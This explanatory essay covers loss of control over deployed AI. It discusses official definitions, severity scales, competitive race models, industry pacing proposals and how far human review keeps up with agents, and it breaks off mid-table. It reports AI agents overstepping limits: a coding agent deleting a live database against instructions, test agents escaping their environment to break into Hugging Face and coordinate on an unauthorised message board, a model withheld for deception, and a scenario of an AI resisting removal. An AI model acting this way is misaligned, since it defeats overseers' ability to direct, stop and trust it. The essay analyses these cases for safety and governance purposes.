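# Losing control of deployed AI systems and the difficulty of regaining it

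## What does it mean to lose control of a deployed AI system?

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reports that Turing cited Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* when he did so. Experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some consider the severe versions implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

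Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether the user is a customer, a government department or the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the deployment environment as one of three conditions for a serious loss of control, along with the system's capabilities and its propensity to use them harmfully. The environment's relevant features are how critical the surrounding processes are, what channels the system has for affecting the world, and what its operators permit it to do. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has few ways to cause a serious loss of control, but a system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself or copy its parameters to other machines.

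Control can fail in different ways. In one hypothetical case, a wholesaler gives a budget and the task of keeping its warehouses full to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself towards a goal someone gives it. The agent begins to order stock that nobody wants, and a manager presses stop. But the agent has already handed parts of the job to programs running under other accounts, so the orders keep arriving. The staff need two days to find and close those accounts.

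The second case is a benefits office whose system decides who receives housing support. The director learns that it is turning away people who qualify. She can switch it off, but she keeps it running because nobody else can do the assessments. The caseworkers left years ago, the office threw out their manuals, and forty thousand households expect a payment on Friday.

These cases involve four abilities that can fail separately: seeing what a system does, directing it, stopping it, and restoring an acceptable earlier state afterwards. The wholesaler could always see what its system was doing, but for two days could neither direct nor stop it. It will mostly restore its earlier state by sending the goods back. The director can see, direct and stop the system, at least formally, but stopping it is not a practical option because she cannot restore an acceptable earlier state.

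Who holds these abilities depends on the kind of deployment. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own system inside the company, often before releasing it or without releasing it at all. Staff may be able to switch the system off, while outsiders cannot see what it is doing. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer can switch off only the copies on its own machines.

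### What the official definitions admit

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. This definition covers directing and stopping a model, but not seeing what it does or reversing its effects. The chapter does list difficulty of reversal elsewhere, as a characteristic that contributes to making a risk systemic but is not essential to it. The glossary extends "use" of a model to use by the company that signed,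 so the chapter can also cover internal deployment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control much more strictly. It describes control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In a loss of control scenario, general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps the condition that systems operate outside anyone's control, but describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

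The new ending in the 2026 wording makes clear that a case counts even when recovery is possible but extremely difficult. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) had pointed out that the earlier wording left this open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole framework on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery, which is reasonable, since emergency planners can do a good deal about the first and very little about the second.

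Two further cases from Stix and colleagues help to distinguish the definitions. In the first, a real incident, an AI coding system wiped a company's live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. In the second, a published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows severely. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

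| Case | EU Code, read literally | 2025 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, stopped after two days | Yes | No: closing the accounts was a clear path | No: the cost was modest |
| Benefits office with a working switch | No: shutdown is possible | No: the office can halt the system | No: the cost is high, but the system is not outside anyone's control |
| Deleted database | Yes | No | No |
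| Administrators locked out of infrastructure | Yes | Yes, unless "no clear path" means no path at all | Yes |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to cover the deleted database. A systemic risk under the Code must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one company's lost data meets neither condition. They are probably right about the intention. But that limit is in the text around the definition, so anyone who uses the definition alone will find losses of control every week.

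The benefits office fails all three tests. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes something close to it as passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. It then focuses on the active kind, where a system's own behaviour undermines control. The 2026 edition moves the passive kind to a footnote and discusses similar cases under human autonomy. The Code's safety chapter is further limited to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its chairs drafted it on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. The chapter would not cover an ordinary eligibility program, however heavily an office depended on that program.

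Sources also disagree somewhat about whether a loss of control must be catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 definition on the ground that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The wording does not quite do that, since it covers how hard it is to regain control but not the harm done in the meantime. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* provides a counterexample: computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without the internet collapsing.

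### Degrees of loss

If the term covers everything from an unintended purchase to extinction, a scale would be more useful than a single threshold. Stix and colleagues proposed one in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They first looked for a definition in other dangerous industries but found none that would transfer to AI. In aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear sector it can mean a mislaid radioactive source. So they studied scenarios instead, to find out what people describe when they write about loss of control in detail.

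They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it gave either a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome or a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause one. A scenario counted as *loss of control* if it fitted any one of four definitions, from the EU Code, the 2025 international report, a US Senate bill, and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. Forty scenarios met at least one definition. From these they kept the 12 that were concrete, meaning that they could put a dollar figure on the outcome. For half of the 12, a published estimate existed for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half they made their own rough calculations.

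They then placed the 12 on a chart with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing further unwanted actions by the AI system and halting the process it has already set going. They compare an interruption to catching a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones up again. Of the four abilities, the persistence scale therefore measures stopping but not restoring.

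The chart yields three bands:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, and the authors do not regard it as loss of control proper.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though possible, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, among them engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.
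- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all four end in human extinction.

Economic loss stands in for both axes. To turn dollars into a score from 0 to 100, the authors use a logarithmic scale on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted form of a threshold from a 2011 risk assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. The line appears at 62 on the chart, which is the logarithm of 1.4 × 10⁹ (about 9.146) divided by the logarithm of 5.5 × 10¹⁴ (about 14.740), times 100. Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points. The same assessment used a lower threshold of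 $100 million for earthquakes, floods and several other hazards. That threshold would put the line at 54, but no scenario would change bands, because the least costly of the 12 costs $30 billion and scores 71.

The chart's weak point is its second axis, because few of the scenarios had enough detail to calculate persistence separately. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes. They acknowledge this in a note and think the two measures are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. But every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the chart shows only one variable. A blackout that costs $50 billion and ends within a week would land on the same spot as a continuing $50 billion loss that nobody can stop. The benefits office, where the sums are modest but getting out is very difficult, belongs in a corner of the chart that this method always leaves empty.

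The filters also affect the result. Apollo Research notes that it is comparatively easy to put a dollar figure on extinction, so extinction scenarios pass the test of concreteness more readily than others. It leaves gradual human disempowerment out of scope because the economic cost is too uncertain. It also infers that the term "loss of control" does not apply below the $1.4 billion line because no scenario falls there. This is weak evidence, since people who write warnings about AI tend to choose large disasters, and 12 passages reflect how they write more than where control ends. Apollo Research itself calls the taxonomy approximate.

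The vocabulary is still useful because it gives different names to a botched purchase and a pandemic. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that loss of control may happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred, and that some minor deviations may be early warnings of worse. Their chart cannot show either possibility.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

All of these accounts take control to be something that people have over a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the people instead. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, they observe, will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, with the proviso that the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. (Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen.)

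Control in this sense has four aspects. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which control theory calls requisite variety. Finally, the parts of an organisation must pursue aims that fit its larger ones. Chin and colleagues then describe loss of control in terms of how each aspect fails.

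People can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI is deciding the cases. An organisation also loses capacity when long reliance on AI weakens its employees' skills, or when it cuts staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. In the Netherlands, AI systems wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud, which has been classed as a failure of alignment between a system and the aims of those who deployed it.

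The invented benefits office fits this account. Its control loop works up to the point of switching the system off, but the office has no variety left, because nobody can take over the assessments. It can therefore no longer reach its goal of paying the people who qualify. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. The director may have lost control of eligibility decisions while the ministry above her still controls the budget, and the applicants may never have had much control of either.

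The drawback of this approach is its breadth. The paper leaves the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, and accepts that losses of control in its sense have long existed. Almost any organisation that fails at its task would qualify, with or without AI. The 2026 wording would be more useful to a government deciding when to declare an emergency, because it at least names a threshold. But that wording would not help an office manager about to dismiss the last caseworkers, who could learn a good deal by asking what the office will be unable to do without them.

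## Why might competition push AI into use faster than people can oversee it?

A manager may dismiss the last experienced caseworkers while fully aware of the risk, because a competing office that has already done so can do the work for less. The argument that competition weakens oversight has four steps:

1. Checks take time. Someone has to test a system, repair what the tests find and train people to supervise it.
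2. Delay has a price. A company may lose customers or investors to whoever goes first, and an army may lose its military position.
3. Each party expects its rivals to go ahead whether or not it waits.
4. Each party therefore accepts fewer checks than it would choose if it were alone.

This argument does not require anyone to be reckless, and it can hold even if everyone wants more checks. Many people inside the industry accept it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement concerns the use of AI to automate AI research, a form of internal deployment, and the speed-up this could bring. It warns that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories could be wrong about what their rivals would do, but the third step of the argument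 is about expectations, so a mistaken belief that rivals will not wait has the same effect as a correct one.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, how much competition reduces safety depends on how close the race is and how much the teams mind losing.

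Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI is safe. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

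Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival must make up the whole lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The rival compares two expected payoffs:

- If it overtakes the leader, it expects about s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e).

The rival gains by overtaking the leader when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger, and the rival gains nothing by undercutting it.

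With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep safety as high as 0.4. The rival could win only by dropping its own safety to 0.2, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because winning that way and letting the leader win are both worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5 in the leader's case). If the leader tried for 0.5, the rival could win with safety just under 0.3, which would be worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. With enmity at 1, the leader can keep safety only at 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A team with no rivals would choose total safety, so all of the danger in this model comes from competition.

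Armstrong and colleagues also consider larger fields and teams that know less. Capabilities now fall at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. If nobody knows even their own capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ. Each such gain is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a fraction 1/n of them when there are n teams. The two balance at s = µ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2:

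| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Information also tends to increase the danger. Two teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that does not know where it stands has only an average chance of changing the result by doing so. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. It is usually highest when they know everyone's, but knowing only their own can be more dangerous when enmity and µ are both low.

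These results depend on several assumptions. Only first place counts, and dropping a precaution always makes a team faster. The teams compete only once, with no regulator, no customers who might avoid a dangerous product, and no way to make a binding agreement. These assumptions fit a race to a single decisive invention better than a market where new AI systems appear every few months and a company that falls behind can soon catch up. In one respect, though, the model understates the incentive to take risks, because every team in it suffers the full harm of a disaster, whereas a real company can leave much of the damage to other people.

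Two developers have written safety rules that allow them to relax their safeguards in response to competitors. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception in its 2025 editions, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to a danger that already existed. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer strongly influences how careful the others are.

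### Firms and armed forces that adopt AI

The same pressure can act on organisations that only buy AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. The software can do almost all of a manager's work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so most companies automate, and the most automated ones start trading mainly with each other. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary for anyone to stop. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short, and humanity dies out.

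Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up. In the last version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies, and stricter countries must follow or decline. Every version ends the same way, which he compares to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and the straggler soon catches up. Correcting or shutting down one company would therefore not be enough, so he recommends reducing the competitive pressure itself. He acknowledges that there have been races to the top and that competition works differently across industries.

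The story does not fully explain why the software lets the farmland disappear. Shareholders need to eat and breathe, so software that really served them would preserve it. At some point a system must have stopped doing what its owners wanted, and competition alone does not explain why. Competition does explain how the owners might stop noticing. A board may begin by meeting regularly to review and correct the software's decisions, then find that the meetings slow the company down, hold fewer of them, and finally tell the software to act without asking. Every board might wish that the others would stop doing this. Competition could plausibly lead to lost oversight in this way without any malicious machine, but the route from there to extinction is much more speculative.

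For armed forces, delay can have much worse consequences than lost revenue. People need time to see what a system is doing, judge it and intervene. If an enemy's system selects targets within seconds, a commander who takes a minute to review each decision is at a serious disadvantage. Enmity is also likely to be greater between hostile states than between software companies, and in the worked example, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 halved the leader's safety.

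Only some military uses carry this danger. Stix and colleagues contrast a system that transliterates archival documents for an army with one that takes part in targeting. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Rivalry between states also limits how far companies can slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead US companies have over companies in authoritarian states, above all China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slow down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects that are not holding back will pull ahead.

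This is a harsher version of the two-team race, because Amodei assumes that the Chinese rival takes no precautions at all. Against such a rival, the leader wins only if its safety is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could keep safety no higher than 0.2, compared with 0.4 against a rival that weighed the risk. If Chinese developers also fear a disaster, Amodei's limit is too strict.

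### Would loss of control follow "eventually"?

Stix and colleagues argue that less oversight would very probably lead to a loss of control in the long run. They accept that organisations may at first be careful about which tools an AI system can use and what it may do without asking, but they expect economic gain and the fear of losing a winner-takes-all contest to weaken this caution. Society would then reach what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which an advanced system has, or could obtain by itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggered it. People could create this state through their own choices, or a system could create it by getting round the limits on it.

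Two kinds of failure could cause a loss of control. One is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend. The other is pure malfunction, which covers every other failure to work as intended. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues point out that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction. They add that the risk changes whenever the system, its permissions or its surroundings change, so each deployment is a gamble, though they do not estimate the probability of failure for any single deployment.

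This argument depends on how a state of vulnerability is defined. AI systems malfunction every day, and a wrong answer about an odd string won't cause a catastrophe. Society may never come close to a state in which any malfunction is enough to cause one. If only rare and particular malfunctions are enough, how soon a catastrophe happens depends on how rare they are.

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. If the chance of a loss of control is p in each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

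1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of losing control is 2% each year, the chance of it happening at least once in 50 years is about 64%. At 0.1% a year, the 50-year chance is about 5%, and it would take roughly a thousand years to reach 64%. Any constant yearly chance above zero makes a loss of control almost certain eventually, but it may be too far off to guide anyone's decisions.

The value of p also doesn't have to stay constant. If it starts at 2% and safeguards halve it every ten years, the total probability over 50 years is about 32%, and it never rises much above 33%. So a lasting risk does not make the event inevitable if people can keep reducing it fast enough.

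The formula also assumes that the years are independent, which is doubtful if one hidden flaw could affect all of them. For example, a widely used design might have an even chance of containing a dangerous flaw that adds a 4% risk each year, and add no risk without the flaw. The risk in the first year is still 2%, but the risk over 50 years is about 44%, because there is an even chance that the design never had the flaw.

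Stix and colleagues do not think disaster is inevitable. They recommend staying out of the state of vulnerability and, if that fails, keeping it from leading to disaster through emergency plans, testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. Those measures lower p in the formula. Competition could raise p by weakening them, and could also increase the number of deployments in which something might go wrong. The word "eventually" is a fair warning about a society that lets competition set its level of safety for decades, but it should not be read as a forecast for one that keeps improving its safeguards.

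### Reasons to doubt the race

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that slow adoption would give overseers time to catch up. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through ordinary work, which can go only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They regard races to the bottom as a problem that varies by industry and that regulators have dealt with before.

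This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or benefits offices will hand everything over to AI within a few years. It is a weaker reason to doubt rapid deployment inside AI developers, which can start using their own models without a procurement process or a new law. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Slow adoption also protects people only if oversight grows at least as quickly, since an office that takes ten years to automate can still end up with nobody who knows how to check the results.

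Safety can also be a selling point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract the best people and other companies copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect.

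If this effect were strong enough, precautions would raise a team's score in the two-team race instead of lowering it. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he agrees that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field. The effect is also limited because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. A company gains little reputation from a long internal test that nobody outside hears about, and a hurried company is likely to drop that kind of check first.

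OpenAI's decision about its GPT-6.1 Astra model is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a planned release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision, announced on 28 September, as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

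Jackson credits OpenAI for this decision and for earlier pauses in development, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. The decision is also hard to interpret because of its timing. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, and it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Technology companies were also facing new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. Keeping a model from customers does not necessarily stop a company's own staff from using it.

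### The proposals to slow down

Leaders of the main AI companies began to call for slower development that same month. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published a plan for "pacing the frontier". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it, but not to stop training models. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours.

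The plan has three parts. The first is to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. This is the only part the company committed to without waiting for others. The second is an agreement between companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

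In November, Amodei added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human direction. He still considered a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defended competition, saying it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

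Any such agreement needs a measure that rivals can compare. Pachocki suggested *pretraining loss*, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Laboratories would promise not to cross a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete system of pacing would have to make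 up for.

Publishing such figures also lets each company see how close its rivals are, which tends to increase the danger in the 2013 model. However, that model does not account for agreements between companies. Companies that want to keep to a shared limit must be able to check on each other, so secrecy could then do more harm than openness.

People caught in a race would also make these proposals, since their complaint is that nobody can safely slow down alone. The proposals therefore don't prove that the race is weak. In the worked example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, an agreement on total safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. With enmity at 1, the leader would gain even more, but the rival would get nothing with or without the agreement and would have no reason to sign. We would therefore expect leaders to campaign hardest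 for pacing and their bitterest rivals to show the least interest.

Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The timing does not show that Amodei was insincere, because a leader who feared a disaster would ask for the same agreement as one who wanted to protect a market position. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the campaign was probably a bid for regulation that suits the companies.

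The test is useful, but a company acting in good faith could fail it if slowing down meant losing its lead to a less careful competitor. A company with a comfortable lead has less of an excuse. The most convincing evidence against the race explanation would be a company that kept holding back after it fell behind. The Astra decision comes closest, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was already outcompeting OpenAI that month. But it involved only one model, withheld under heavy political pressure while OpenAI's main competitors were also promising to slow down.

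## Is human oversight keeping up with AI agents?

One argument for slowing AI down is that competition leaves people too little time to check AI systems. Oversight can fall behind because agents produce more work than people can read, or because events move faster than people can decide what to do. Ten reviewers can read roughly ten times as much as one, but they don't reach a decision ten times as fast, so hiring helps much less with the second problem than with the first.

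### The arithmetic of review

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month and that its staff review half of them. Over the next year the number of actions grows 4.6-fold, while the staff's capacity to review grows by 20%. The agents now take 460,000 actions a month and the staff can review 60,000, so the reviewed share has fallen to about 13%. In general:

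new share = old share × (growth in review capacity ÷ growth in actions)

The staff are reviewing more actions than ever, but the number of unreviewed actions has risen eightfold, from 50,000 to 400,000. After a second year at the same rates, the share of actions reviewed would be about 3%.

The starting share and the 20% are invented, but the 4.6 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much the capacity to run AI agents grew (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Capacity is only a rough stand-in for the number of actions, because some of it may go unused and agents may use the rest to think for longer before they act. Computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and with that figure the reviewed share would fall to 23%.

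Growth inside a single company can be much faster. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If actions doubled every month, the reviewed share in the example would fall below 7% in three months. It would be unreasonable to project that rate over a whole year, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase. But *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. Those agents could work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States, so assigning a human supervisor to each agent is not feasible.

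Reviewing a small share of actions can still be useful. Reviewers who check 13% of actions at random have a 13% chance of seeing any particular action, but a 50% chance of seeing at least one of five similar actions and a 94% chance with twenty. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated behaviour than a single disastrous action. They also depend on the reviewer recognising the problem.

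The speed of AI agents is harder for human overseers to deal with. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. At one minute per event, a person would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read them all. Spread evenly over 48 hours, the events would have come about ten seconds apart.

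### How closely people check in practice

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that developers then review it. The figure was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Reviewers have to do more than they used to because they may be the first people to think about the code, whereas a programmer who writes code by hand has thought about it before a colleague reviews it.

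Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This is evidence that developers have not yet handed the work over to AI agents. It is weaker evidence of oversight, because an engineer can give an agent good instructions and then barely read the result.

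Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more detail about how users supervise agents. It analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets these results as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

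This is plausible, although users mostly interrupted over the quality of the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention, but they may not be looking for harm. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the comparison may overstate how much experience changed their behaviour.

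People were less involved in difficult work. On the interface for other companies' software, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The longest turns, or stretches of unsupervised work, also got longer. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

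Anthropic believes its models could already handle more autonomy than users give them. If users come to agree, the amount of unreviewed work will grow even without better models. Use of coding agents is also growing. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

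More encouragingly, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, agents at the company in the worked example would take about 3,700 irreversible actions a month after its year of growth, well within the 60,000 its staff can review. But staff would first need a reliable way to identify those actions. In Anthropic's study, Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Judging actions one at a time would also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps all look harmless.

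Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output, makes review less effective than these figures imply. If staff look at 13% of actions and notice 60% of the errors in them, they find only about 8% of all errors. Neither Google's figures nor Anthropic's measure this tendency, because careful and careless approvals are recorded the same way. Researchers could measure it by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers let through. Figures for approval or involvement are best read as upper limits on how much real checking happens.

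The shortage of checking extends beyond software. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. These are the scientists' own estimates, but they fit the general pattern that AI makes work easier to produce and leaves the unfinished part to whoever has to verify it.

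### What OpenAI's staff noticed and decided

The Hugging Face break-in is a good case for judging oversight because OpenAI has published an account of what its staff knew and when. It happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents left their test environment and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test.

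The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a shorter account it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message on what becomes an unauthorised message board. It asks other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access. |
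| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
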